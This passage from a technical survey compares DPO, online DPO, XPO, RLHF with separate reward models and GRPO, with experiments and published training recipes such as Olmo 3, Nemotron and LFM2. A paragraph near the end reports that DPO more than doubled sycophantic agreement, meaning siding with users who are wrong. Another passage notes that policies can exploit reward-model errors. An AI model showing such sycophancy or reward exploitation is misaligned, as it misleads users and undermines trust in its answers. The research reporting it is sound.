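Training can make this worse by narrowing the range of answers. In their maths runs, both online DPO and GRPO sharply reduced the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which measures how varied its choices are. Adding a reward for entropy did not reliably keep it stable. Chat training with a reward model reduced entropy less, perhaps because a reward model can give different scores to answers that a pass-or-fail check would score the same.

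*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) shows that the problem can be severe even with only two possible answers. Suppose the better answer has a reward of 1, the other has a reward of 0, and the reference model gives the better one once in a million tries. With beta at 0.05, the best policy would give the better answer 99.8% of the time. But online DPO samples two answers per round from a policy that starts as the reference model, so it would need around 500,000 rounds to sample the better answer once. Xie and colleagues prove that the number of rounds for which online DPO can remain far from the best policy grows exponentially as beta falls, and is at least 134,000 at a beta of 0.01. PPO has the same weakness, since it also samples from the current policy without seeking out unusual answers.

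Their remedy, XPO, adds one term to the online DPO loss:

DPO loss + alpha × log policy(answer sampled from the reference model)

Minimising the extra term makes the reference model's typical answers less likely, which moves probability to answers that the model has rarely produced. Each round then compares a new answer from the policy with one from the reference model. Offline DPO can also shift probability to unfamiliar answers by accident, but XPO does so by design, and new labels can correct the policy if those answers are bad.

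Xie and colleagues prove that XPO can find a nearly optimal policy with a reasonable number of comparisons even if the reference model has poor coverage. In a preliminary experiment, XPO matched other versions of online DPO while using much less preference data. The proof assumes that labels reflect the true reward. This is a strong assumption if a reward model supplies the labels, because XPO is designed to generate unfamiliar answers, where the reward model's scores are least reliable. A program that checks answers would be a safer source of labels.

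### New abilities or sharper old ones

These limits underlie a dispute about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. One test is to give the original model a very large number of tries. If it eventually solves everything the trained model solves, training may only have made it more reliable.

But the two possibilities are hard to separate. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the original model gets each one right half the time. It solves the whole problem in about 0.1% of tries, so it would need roughly 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of at least one success. If training on easier problems raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the model solves the problem 35% of the time. This could be described as sharpening an existing ability, because the model could already do each step, or as adding a new one, because it almost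 never solved the whole problem before.

In *Large Language Model Post-Training*, a survey of training methods, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) draw a similar practical distinction. They ask whether the model reaches a useful partial answer often enough, and whether it then gives the right next token enough probability. They say reinforcement learning often improves behaviour the model can already reach, but with stronger guidance it can also help the model reach lines of reasoning that were hard to reach before. Offline preference training, in their classification, usually reshapes existing behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning can do either, because its examples may come from people or from a stronger model.

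Stored answers have an advantage when the model almost never succeeds by itself, because a single demonstration can show it a solution that thousands of its own attempts might miss. Once the model succeeds some of the time, training can switch to its own new answers and correct the mistakes it makes in them.

### An agent trained offline

Generating new answers during training can also be slow and expensive. A deep research agent is a language model that answers difficult questions by searching the web, reading pages and deciding what to look up next, often over ten or more steps. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tried GRPO on an agent with 8 billion parameters, and 50 training steps cost about $350 in search fees and took 20 to 30 minutes each. They argue that such an agent can do well without online reinforcement learning.

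The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 33,000 successful research sessions recorded with proprietary models. The fine-tuned model then made several attempts at each task, and a language model scored them. The researchers paired the two best attempts with the two worst and removed any pair without a clear difference in score, which left about 21,000 pairs for DPO. The method is offline, but the pairs came from the model they were about to train, the kind of stored data that had worked best in the earlier sampling experiments.

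WebExplorer-8B, an agent of the same size, used online reinforcement learning. These are the percentages of questions that each model answered correctly on six benchmarks:

| Benchmark | OffSeeker before DPO | OffSeeker after DPO | WebExplorer-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 47.6 | 51.5 | 47.6 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 24.2 | 26.6 | 31.8 |
| BrowseComp | 10.6 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| HLE | 11.7 | 13.8 | 12.4 |
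| XBench-DeepSearch | 48.0 | 49.0 | 53.0 |
| WebWalkerQA | 60.0 | 61.7 | 58.0 |

OffSeeker scored higher on three benchmarks and lower on three, including both versions of BrowseComp, which tests persistent searching for hard-to-find facts. The two models also had different training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of online training. DPO added only 1.0 to 3.9 points to OffSeeker's scores after fine-tuning.

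Zhou and colleagues estimate that WebExplorer-8B's online training cost at least $2,918 in search fees, compared with nothing for OffSeeker. This comparison overstates the saving because it leaves out the searches needed to record OffSeeker's sessions and pairs. However, a developer pays for those searches only once, and others can reuse the data.

Larger agents trained online were not always better than OffSeeker. WebSailor-32B, with four times as many parameters, was about level with it, scoring 53.2 on GAIA and 25.5 on BrowseComp-ZH. WebSailor-v2, with 30 billion parameters, did better, scoring 74.1 and 44.1 on the same tests. Its size may explain some of this lead, but reinforcement learning raised its scores by 6.7 to 15.8 points over fine-tuning alone on the four benchmarks with results for both versions. For DeepDive-9B, which is closer to OffSeeker in size, reinforcement learning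 changed the scores by between −0.6 and 3.0 points on three benchmarks, no better than OffSeeker's gains from DPO.

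## Whether a separate reward model learns more from the same comparisons

In several of the online experiments, a reward model trained on DPO's own comparisons scored the new answers, and online training still did better. This is puzzling, because a reward model can't contain more information about raters' preferences than the comparisons it learned from. The policy's new answers add none either, since no person judges them. Swamy and colleagues cite the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing data can't add information about its source. By this argument, RLHF should do no better than DPO.

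### Two routes to the same policy

The puzzle is harder to explain given their proof that DPO and reinforcement learning with a separate reward model have the same optimal solutions when the reward model and the policy can express the same set of rewards. Reward-model training picks the reward in that set that makes the recorded choices most likely. DPO uses the same criterion, so it finds the same reward, expressed as a policy. Reinforcement learning then looks for the best policy for that reward, which DPO has already found.

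To find out where this reasoning fails, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They compared an offline route with one that uses a separate reward model, and used the DPO loss for both so that differences between DPO and PPO could not affect the result. On the offline route, they trained the policy directly on about 93,000 stored comparisons. On the other, they first trained a reward model on the same comparisons, starting from the same fine-tuned model and adding one layer that outputs a score. The policy then wrote 25 summaries per prompt, and they trained it on the ones that the reward model ranked highest and lowest.

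With GPT-4o as the judge, training with a separate reward model gave a win rate 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed about the same with fewer training comparisons. A round of this training also improved a policy that had already finished offline DPO, without any new human judgements. The policy generated all its summaries in one batch before training, so continually refreshed summaries can't explain the gap.

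### Explanations that fell short

Perhaps DPO controls drift from the reference model less well, as the coverage argument suggests. But both routes used the same loss and penalty here, and measuring KL divergence on new answers narrowed the gap in earlier work but did not close it. The extra pairs may instead make optimisation easier even if they are redundant, just as filling in more squares makes a sudoku easier. If so, adding more pairs should help further, but nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the win rate.

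The stored summaries came from many different models, and reward models might also make better use of such varied data. To test this, Swamy and colleagues built a narrower dataset where the fine-tuned model wrote both summaries in every pair and GPT-4o chose the winner. A round with the reward model still improved the finished DPO policy. However, when both routes started from the fine-tuned model, they now did about equally well. This suggests that much of the original gap came from training on the policy's own summaries, regardless of who labelled them, although the researchers doubt that such summaries have any value in themselves.

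They also found that the separate reward model was better than DPO's implicit reward at predicting held-out comparisons and at picking the best of several new summaries. This doesn't explain why the separate model did better, since both scorers started from the same model and used the same data.

### When judging is simpler than writing

Swamy and colleagues favour an explanation called the generation-verification gap, which means that judging an answer can be simpler than producing one. They give the example of a maze, where judging a route only requires checking that it reaches the goal without crossing a wall, while producing one requires a policy that picks the right direction at every point.

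Neural networks often learn simple functions from fewer examples, even when they are large enough to represent complicated ones. If the true reward is simple, a reward model can learn it from few comparisons. Reinforcement learning then searches only the policies that are best for some simple reward, whereas DPO searches all policies, including many that fit the comparisons but correspond to complicated rewards.

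Shi and colleagues derive what the policy has to learn in addition to the reward. Suppose every answer has two words, and the reward is 1 if the second word is polite and 0 if it isn't. The reference model chooses a polite second word 50% of the time after "Well" and 10% of the time after "Look". With beta at 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of starting with "Well" rather than "Look" by about 5. The reward doesn't depend on the first word, but the policy has to learn how often each opening leads to a polite ending. In a longer answer, it has to learn this kind of thing at every token.

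Two results fit the explanation that a separate reward model helps when judging is simpler than writing. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging summaries is fairly simple. When Swamy and colleagues changed the task to two-word summaries, where writing is hardly more complicated than judging, using a separate reward model gained only about one percentage point.

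They also tried making it as hard to judge a summary as to write one, by using ROUGE-L as the reward. ROUGE-L measures how many words in a summary match a human-written reference summary in the same order. Judging by this measure requires knowing the reference summary, and a model that knew it could write it out. Training with a separate reward model did not improve the score, although there was still room to improve, since a second pass of offline DPO raised it slightly.

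The explanation also implies that the gap should disappear with enough comparisons. The gap didn't shrink as the dataset grew. The researchers say this is because even the full dataset was far too small. That may be true, but it makes this part of the explanation hard to test.

### Sensitivity to surface wording

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, agree that implicit rewards are often less accurate but reject the generation-verification gap as the reason. An implicit reward measures change from the reference model, so it can rank every correct answer above every wrong one even if the policy almost never produces a correct one. Suppose the reference model produces a correct answer once in a trillion tries, and beta is 0.1. A policy that scores correct answers one point higher than wrong ones makes them at most about 22,000 times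 as likely as the reference model does, or about once in 45 million tries.

They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find in general. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model to tell correct routes from incorrect ones. On new networks, the implicit reward was right 99.3% of the time and a separate reward model was right 98.0% of the time, but the policy behind the implicit reward wrote no correct routes.

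Razin and colleagues instead trace the difference to how one update affects the scores of other answers. If the model's internal vectors stay fixed, training a separate reward model on one pair changes the score of a new answer by

learning rate × w × N · ( C − R )

Here N, C and R are the model's final internal vectors for the new, chosen and rejected answers, and w is again the probability of the wrong choice under the current scores. These vectors partly represent meaning, so a paraphrase of the chosen answer usually gains score too. For an implicit reward, the change also depends on which tokens the answers share. Raising the probability of one word lowers the probability of others that could appear in the same place, including synonyms, so the reward for a paraphrase can fall.

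In a small experiment, the models learned to prefer answers that agreed with a statement to answers that disagreed. The separate reward model and the implicit reward both ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the separate reward model was still always right, but the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so training had pushed the scores of paraphrases the wrong way.

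The researchers then trained both kinds of reward on ordinary datasets, using six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and three seeds. The table gives the average share of pairs that each ranked correctly:

| Trained on | Tested on | Separate reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
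| Maths | Same maths dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Another maths dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The separate reward model did better when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same. It did no better on new subjects, and the implicit reward was clearly better at judging maths and code after training on chat. Neither explanation accounts for that result, and Razin and colleagues leave it open. They ruled out two other possible causes of the general difference: that the implicit reward includes a reference model, and that it uses internal vectors from the middle of an answer.

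Both accounts can be partly right. Razin and colleagues accept that the generation-verification gap may help explain why RLHF produces better policies, even if it doesn't explain why implicit rewards rank answers less accurately. The Hamiltonian experiment is evidence against the stronger claim by Swamy and colleagues that learning an implicit reward is as hard as learning to write good answers. But the answers in that experiment are lists of points with no synonyms, so an implicit reward's sensitivity to wording would do little harm.

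The ROUGE-L result fits both explanations. ROUGE-L measures word overlap, so a scorer that relies on surface wording should do well at it. To separate the explanations, an experiment would need a task where judging is much simpler than writing but wording hardly varies. It would also have to compare the finished policies as well as the accuracy of the rewards.

### When one of the models is too limited

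So far the reward model and the policy have had similar capacity. Shi and colleagues drop this assumption and ask which method wins, with unlimited data, when one of the models cannot represent what it needs to learn:

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can express the best policy** | Both methods find it | DPO does at least as well |
| **Policy cannot** | RLHF does at least as well | Either can win |

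If only the policy is limited, DPO may find a worse policy than RLHF, as in the earlier example of a policy with one adjustable parameter. Sampling new answers for DPO does not always fix this, because the policy is still limited. If only the reward model is limited, RLHF optimises the wrong reward, while DPO can still find the best policy. If both models are limited but can express the same rewards, RLHF and offline DPO do equally well, and online DPO can beat both.

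Shi and colleagues checked these results on safety data using GPT-2-large, with an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. When they froze half of the policy's layers and gave RLHF the true reward, it beat online DPO. When they trained the whole policy but only the last block and output layer of the reward model, online DPO did better. The models were small and the limits artificial, but the results show that the ranking of the two methods can reverse without any change in the task.

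In practice, the policy is more likely than the reward model to be limited by its capacity. The policy has to represent how each token affects the rest of the answer, whereas the reward model only has to score the finished text. This helps explain why InstructGPT's reward model could be so much smaller than its largest policy.

### How much data each method needs

Limited data can also give a separate reward model an advantage. Shi and colleagues study a task with two-token answers, where only k of d possible features affect the reward. If n is the number of comparisons, the squared error in the learned reward differences shrinks roughly in proportion to

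separate reward model: k × log d / n

DPO: d / n

With 1,000 features of which 5 matter, the first numerator is about 35 and the second is 1,000. The policy can't rely on only those 5 features because it also has to represent how the first token affects the second, which can involve all of them.

The faster rate requires searching for the best set of k features, which is impractical when d is large. A practical method has a guarantee of only √(k log d / n). The proof that DPO can't beat d / n requires n to be at least about d², and with that much data the practical method's guarantee is weaker than DPO's. The theorem therefore shows that a simple reward can be easier to learn than the matching policy, but not that ordinary reward-model training achieves this. An experiment with GPT-2-large gives some practical support, since a separate reward model outperformed the implicit reward as the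 training data shrank from 9,000 comparisons to 1,000.

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, derive error rates for the policy itself. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d_R features and that the policy's log-probabilities depend in the same way on d_P features. Leaving out constants and a term that reflects the KL penalty, the expected loss of true reward is

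RLHF: √( d_R / n )

DPO: d_P / ( beta × n )

RLHF's error thus depends on how complicated the reward is, and DPO's on how complicated the policy is. Four times as many comparisons halve RLHF's error and quarter DPO's, so DPO starts out worse but catches up. If beta is 0.1 and the reward has 100 features, the formulas give these values:

| Comparisons | RLHF | DPO, policy with 100 features | DPO, policy with 1,000 features |
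|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.01 |

DPO catches up at 10,000 comparisons if the policy is as simple as the reward, but needs a million if the policy has ten times as many features. The calculation leaves out constants, so only the pattern is meaningful, not the exact numbers of comparisons.

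Beta appears in DPO's rate because the reward gap equals beta times a gap in log-probabilities. When beta is small, a small error in the estimated reward becomes a large error in the policy. A large beta avoids this but keeps the policy close to the reference model, which also lowers the reward. Nika and colleagues calculate that the best beta is proportional to √( d_P / n ). DPO's error then shrinks like √( d_P / n ), so the comparison with RLHF depends on whether the reward or the policy has fewer features.

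DPO can also gain the advantage if the true reward is not a weighted sum of the features. RLHF then has an extra error that no amount of data removes. DPO can shrink this error by lowering beta as the dataset grows, as long as the policy class is still adequate.

These rates are hard to apply to real language models, which have no obvious number of features. Nika and colleagues expect RLHF to do better for language models because there are usually more dimensions than comparisons. But their DPO rate holds only when there is enough data, so the theory is least certain when there are fewer comparisons than dimensions.

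### Teaching DPO with a reward model's probabilities

If a separate reward model learns more from the comparisons, a developer could pass on what it has learned without generating new answers. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, first tested whether the reward model does learn more. They treated the judgments of a 7-billion-parameter reward model as correct and used them to relabel a public dataset. They then trained Pythia models on the new labels, some with DPO and others as separate reward models.

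The separate reward models estimated the true preference probabilities more accurately. Zhang and colleagues also generated between 2 and 16 new answers per prompt from the policy, and tested how well each scorer identified the best and the worst. The separate reward model was more accurate for every number of answers. In another test, they flipped training labels at random. The implicit reward could memorise these labels completely, while the separate model's accuracy stayed at chance. This supports the idea that DPO searches a larger set of possible rewards, including many that only fit noise.

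Their method, DP3O, replaces DPO's all-or-nothing label with a target probability:

target = alpha + ( 1 − alpha ) × p

where p is the reward model's probability that the chosen answer is better. If p is 0.7 and alpha is 0.5, the target is 0.85, and the loss is lowest when the implicit rewards also give the chosen answer an 85% chance of winning. This resembles conservative DPO, except that the assumed chance of a labelling error differs from pair to pair. Setting alpha to 1 gives ordinary DPO.

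They compared DP3O with three rounds of iterative DPO. The win rates below are averages of two comparisons, one with the starting model's answers and one with the dataset's chosen answers:

| Method | Accurate labels | 30% of labels flipped | 45% of labels flipped | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% | 0.92 hours |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% | 1.55 hours |
| Iterative DPO | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% | 2.67 hours |

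With accurate labels, DP3O closed about half the gap between offline and iterative DPO, though Zhang and colleagues call its performance comparable to that of iterative DPO. The separate reward model therefore seems to explain part of the benefit of iterative training, and the new answers probably explain much of the rest. DP3O did worse when the probabilities came from an implicit reward, so the improvement isn't only due to softer labels. The benefit was smaller on a standard chat test with larger models, where DP3O raised the length-adjusted win rate from 15.1% to 17.6% for Mistral-7B and from 18.2% to 19.3% for Llama-3-8B.

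### What a separate reward model is worth in practice

A reward model can score answers to prompts that no rater has seen, as InstructGPT's did. The benefit depends on whether the policy learns anything new from the extra prompts, and in the summarisation experiment it learned little. Developers can also use the same reward model to filter training data, label pairs for DPO, or pick the best of several answers after training. They can use a DPO policy's implicit reward for some of these tasks. Swamy and colleagues found that filtering the policy's own summaries with the implicit reward raised the win rate, but that a separate reward model ranked the summaries much more accurately.

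Developers can also inspect a separate reward model before training a policy on it. They can check its accuracy on held-out comparisons, then paraphrase or translate the answers and see whether the ranking changes. If it fails these tests, they can retrain it without changing the policy. With DPO, the scorer and the policy are the same network, so correcting one changes the other.

The main risk is that the policy learns to exploit the reward model's errors. When 45% of the labels were wrong, the reward model was unreliable, and iterative DPO trained on its mistakes in every round. After three rounds, the policy beat its starting model in only 17% of comparisons, while offline DPO on the same labels won 52%. Razin and colleagues also found that separate reward models give larger score differences than implicit rewards, relative to the overall spread of scores. Larger differences make reinforcement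 learning faster, but presumably also make wrong scores more harmful.

Scoring new prompts is even riskier when they cover a new subject. After training on chat, the separate reward models ranked only 62% of maths and code pairs correctly, so a developer who used one to train a policy on such prompts would give the policy many wrong labels.

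## How published models combine the two methods

Most of the experiments so far treated DPO and reinforcement learning as alternatives. Developers who publish their training recipes have often used both, with DPO first. DPO usually trains on stored preference pairs, while reinforcement learning uses verifiable rewards, scores from a judge model, or both. Because the feedback differs, the recipes provide little evidence about which method makes better use of the same comparisons, but they do show what developers use each method for.

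### The first DPO models

Lambert recalls that when DPO appeared in May 2023, many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF with open-source tools, and most openly available assistants had only been through supervised fine-tuning. DPO gave these groups a preference-training stage they could run. Lambert lists Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 2, Tülu 3 and NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B among the well-known models that used DPO or a variant. Most of the later DPO recipes used comparisons labelled by a strong language model instead of by people.

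NVIDIA trained Nemotron-4 340B with a method already far more complex than that of the 2023 paper. According to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), NVIDIA added a supervised term to the DPO loss and used a reward model to select pairs with good chosen answers. It tried betas between 0.0003 and 0.003, far below the usual 0.1. Three further rounds of training then fitted the gap between the implicit rewards to the gap between the reward model's scores, which prevented overfitting, according to the report. NVIDIA therefore still used a reward model in this stage, but did not use PPO.

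SmolLM3, a small open model that can write out its reasoning before answering, was trained in a simpler way. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3 3B* lists extra training on 140 billion tokens of reasoning text, then supervised fine-tuning, then Anchored Preference Optimization, a method related to DPO. The preference stage added 15 to 20 percentage points on instruction-following tests, according to *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), a summary of Hugging Face's account of the project. SmolLM3 had no reinforcement learning stage, so its results can't show whether one would have raised scores further.

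### What each stage added to Olmo 3

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI combined supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in OLMo 2. In *Olmo 3* (2025), Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues applied the same three stages to reasoning models and reported the models' scores after each stage.

Olmo 3 Think writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Its DPO data covered 200,000 prompts. The chosen answers came from a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion, a pairing based on the delta learning results of Geng and colleagues. The reinforcement learning stage used a modified version of GRPO on about 105,000 prompts. Programs checked the answers on maths, code and precise instructions, and a language model graded the chat answers. These are the scores of the 32-billion-parameter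 model:

| Benchmark | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning | After longer reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
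| PopQA (factual recall) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

DPO improved every score here except instruction following, which got slightly worse. Reinforcement learning then nearly doubled the instruction-following score, as one might expect when a program can check whether an answer obeys each instruction. But it also undid DPO's gains elsewhere. The chat score returned to exactly its level before DPO, and factual recall ended lower than it had been before DPO.

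Chat quality declined even though the reinforcement learning data included chat prompts. In a test with a 7-billion-parameter model, training on instruction following alone had raised the instruction-following score but lowered the chat score, and mixing in other tasks had prevented that loss. The mixture evidently didn't prevent it over the larger model's longer run. Ettinger and colleagues had also removed the KL penalty from this stage, and they report no resulting over-optimisation or instability. They don't test whether a penalty would have preserved the chat score.

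Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly, without the long reasoning. Its 32-billion-parameter version gained much more from DPO:

| Benchmark | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| ZebraLogic | 30.6 | 51.1 | 61.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 |
| IFBench | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 |
| PopQA | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 |
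| AlpacaEval 2 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| Safety tests | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

DPO accounts for about three quarters of the total improvement in programming and two thirds in logic puzzles, but less than a third in competition maths. These shares vary with model size. For the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model, DPO lowered the programming score from 20.0 to 18.8, and reinforcement learning raised it to 29.5.

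### Whether the DPO stage is necessary

Scores after each stage can't show what reinforcement learning would have achieved without DPO. Ettinger and colleagues tested this with the 7-billion-parameter Think model, running 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning from the fine-tuned version and from the DPO version:

| Stages | Average of ten benchmarks | GPQA (science) | LiveCodeBench | IFEval (instructions) |
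|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 70.1 | 45.8 | 67.8 | 77.9 |
| Then DPO | 72.7 | 48.6 | 75.1 | 75.9 |
| Then reinforcement learning, without DPO | 71.9 | 42.7 | 70.7 | 82.8 |
| Then DPO and reinforcement learning | 74.1 | 50.2 | 73.4 | 82.3 |

The two stages complement each other. DPO alone raised the average benchmark score by 2.6 points, reinforcement learning alone by 1.8, and the two together by 4.0. The researchers conclude that the DPO version is the better starting point for reinforcement learning, and it led to a clearly higher average than starting without DPO. However, a third of that lead comes from GPQA, the noisiest benchmark in their suite, and each result comes from a single run. On IFEval, skipping DPO made no real difference.

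DPO probably helped partly because it gave reinforcement learning more successes to learn from. The DPO version had less varied output than the fine-tuned one, yet it solved more AIME problems when allowed up to 32 attempts. This is some evidence that offline preference training can do more than make a model more reliable at what it could already do.

When the team fine-tuned a development version of the model on the chosen answers alone, its average score fell from 70.3 to 64.5. DPO, which paired the same answers with the weaker model's answers, raised it to 72.9. The model had already learned from better examples than the chosen answers, but the contrast between good and bad answers was still useful.

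Reinforcement learning took much more time and money than DPO. For the 32-billion-parameter Think model, a full search over DPO learning rates took about 18 hours, with 64 GPUs per run, although cluster problems spread the work over several days. The first round of reinforcement learning took about five days, at least one of them lost to stability problems, and the longer version took another 21 days on 224 GPUs. At the $2 per GPU-hour the researchers assume, those 21 days cost about $226,000. A DPO run that lasted the full 18 hours would have cost about $2,300.

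Most of the computing power went into generating answers, which averaged more than 10,000 tokens. The team used 20 machines to generate them and only 8 to update the policy, and those 8 still spent 75% of their time waiting. The extra time mostly improved maths, logic and instruction following. Performance was still improving when the team stopped for lack of computing power.

DPO also had a side effect that the benchmarks did not reveal. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often models show sycophantic agreement, which means siding with the user even when the user is wrong. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the rate more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Training only on pairs from the strong and weak Qwen models produced more sycophantic agreement than training only on pairs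 labelled by a GPT judge. A training recipe can therefore pass on an unwanted trait through data that looks unrelated to it, and later reinforcement learning won't necessarily remove the trait if the rewards don't measure it.

### DPO for a specific fault

Liquid AI makes small models for phones and laptops. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes supervised fine-tuning, then preference training, then merging several trained versions into one model. The company chose direct preference methods because they offered a good balance between capability and how quickly it could try new versions. The report lists no reinforcement learning stage, although Lambert describes LFM2 as finishing with one. Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM2.5* describes the next generation, in which reinforcement learning follows preference training.

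For LFM2's preference data, the fine-tuned model wrote five answers for each of about a million conversations. A panel of judge models scored these along with the stored answers, and the best and worst became a pair. In a tie, the model's own answer took priority. Filtering left about 700,000 conversations. Most pairs could therefore contain answers the model might give, but training was still offline.

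Liquid AI also addressed two known weaknesses of DPO. It had already added chosen answers from other sources to the fine-tuning data, which brought the starting model closer to the preference pairs. Its loss divided each implicit reward by the answer's length, and some versions also included a term that scores the two answers separately, which can keep their probabilities from drifting.

A later model provides one of the clearest published examples of the two methods working on the same behaviour. Small reasoning models sometimes repeat a passage over and over without ever reaching an answer. In Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking*, the company reports how often this happened on a set of representative prompts:

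| Stage | Answers stuck in a loop |
|---|---|
| Training on reasoning text | 15.74% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 14.98% |
| DPO | 4.32% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.36% |

For DPO, the fine-tuned model wrote six answers to each prompt, and a judge model picked the best as the chosen answer. If any of the six contained a loop, that one became the rejected answer, regardless of the judge's score. During reinforcement learning, the reward included a penalty for repeated sequences of words.

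Supervised fine-tuning barely reduced loops, presumably because a model can't learn what to avoid from good examples alone. DPO removed 71% of the remaining loops, and reinforcement learning then removed 92% of those left. Loops suit binary feedback well because they are easy to recognise and the model already produced enough of them to supply rejected answers. After DPO, loops were so rare that a new set of stored pairs would have contained few examples, but reinforcement learning could still penalise them whenever they appeared. The figures don't show whether reinforcement learning would have done as well without DPO.

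### Recipes that leave DPO out

By August 2026, Liquid AI had changed its own recipe. *LFM2.5-2.6B* describes a model for agent tasks, such as planning and using software tools, and lists no DPO stage. After supervised fine-tuning, the company uses reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards to train a separate specialist model for each of several areas, including maths, code and tool use. In the next stage, called on-policy distillation, the main model writes its own answers and the specialist for the relevant area gives feedback on every token. Finally, the company uses GRPO to train the main model on realistic tasks inside agent software, with a reward that combines a judge's rubric, automatic checks and a strict safety test.

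Liquid AI doesn't explain why it left out preference pairs, but unlike them, on-policy distillation uses new answers from the current model and gives feedback on each part of an answer. It also needs good teachers, so the company first had to train specialist models. These start from the same fine-tuned version as the main model, so their feedback stays close to what the main model might write, which helps keep training stable. Zhao and colleagues similarly treat distillation as a way to preserve abilities and carry them between training stages, not just to make models smaller.

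Lambert lists NVIDIA's Nemotron 3, from December 2025, as a model that mixed DPO with the loss from Binary Classifier Optimisation in one offline stage. But *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) also describes substantial reinforcement learning. NVIDIA trained this model on verifiable rewards in all its task environments at once, which improved its abilities smoothly and evenly. It also used RLHF to improve chat, with a reward model of 235 billion parameters and a policy of 30 billion. In InstructGPT, by contrast, the reward model was much smaller than the largest policy.

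For the 550-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra Training Recipe* lists supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and then repeated rounds of on-policy distillation from several teachers, but no DPO stage. NVIDIA still uses RLHF, and the *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra Technical Report* covers the release of the reward model used for it. NVIDIA built the preference stage of its largest 2024 model around DPO and a close relative, so its approach has changed considerably in two years.

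### How useful DPO still is

DPO now rarely comes up in discussions of the most advanced models. Lambert's explanation is that DPO reliably produces a good model, but most large labs have enough engineers to use methods that can produce a better one. DPO helps most in recipes like Olmo's, where the training data come from many teacher models and leave the policy with an uneven distribution over answers. In a cleaner recipe, there may be less for DPO to correct.

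Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, calls these ideas hypotheses. The Olmo experiments don't test the part about many teachers. A test would need to compare DPO's benefit after fine-tuning on one teacher's data with its benefit after fine-tuning on data from several. Liquid AI's results suggest that the explanation is incomplete, because DPO removed most of the loops using pairs the model had written itself. The looping was already common before supervised fine-tuning, so a mixture of teachers in that stage probably didn't cause it.

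Ettinger and colleagues, who include Lambert, make a stronger case for DPO than Lambert's summary does. They point out that most developers of reasoning models skip preference training because they see it as a way to match human tastes. They used it to improve Olmo 3's maths and programming, and the results support that use. The two positions are compatible, because DPO can improve a model before reinforcement learning even if a lab with more resources could get the same improvement another way.

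Lambert's account fits the changes at Liquid AI and NVIDIA, but outsiders can't check how far it applies to the strongest closed models, because their developers don't publish comparable results for each training stage. In his textbook, Lambert also predicts that the infrastructure built for reasoning models will draw developers back to reinforcement learning for preference training and make its small advantage over DPO permanent.

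Developers who adapt a finished model have different constraints from the lab that made it. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5 2.6B Base* (2026) provides code for fine-tuning with either DPO or GRPO, although the company lists only GRPO in its own recipe for the model. Both versions use LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. A developer who has already collected comparisons can use DPO without setting up a way to score new answers.
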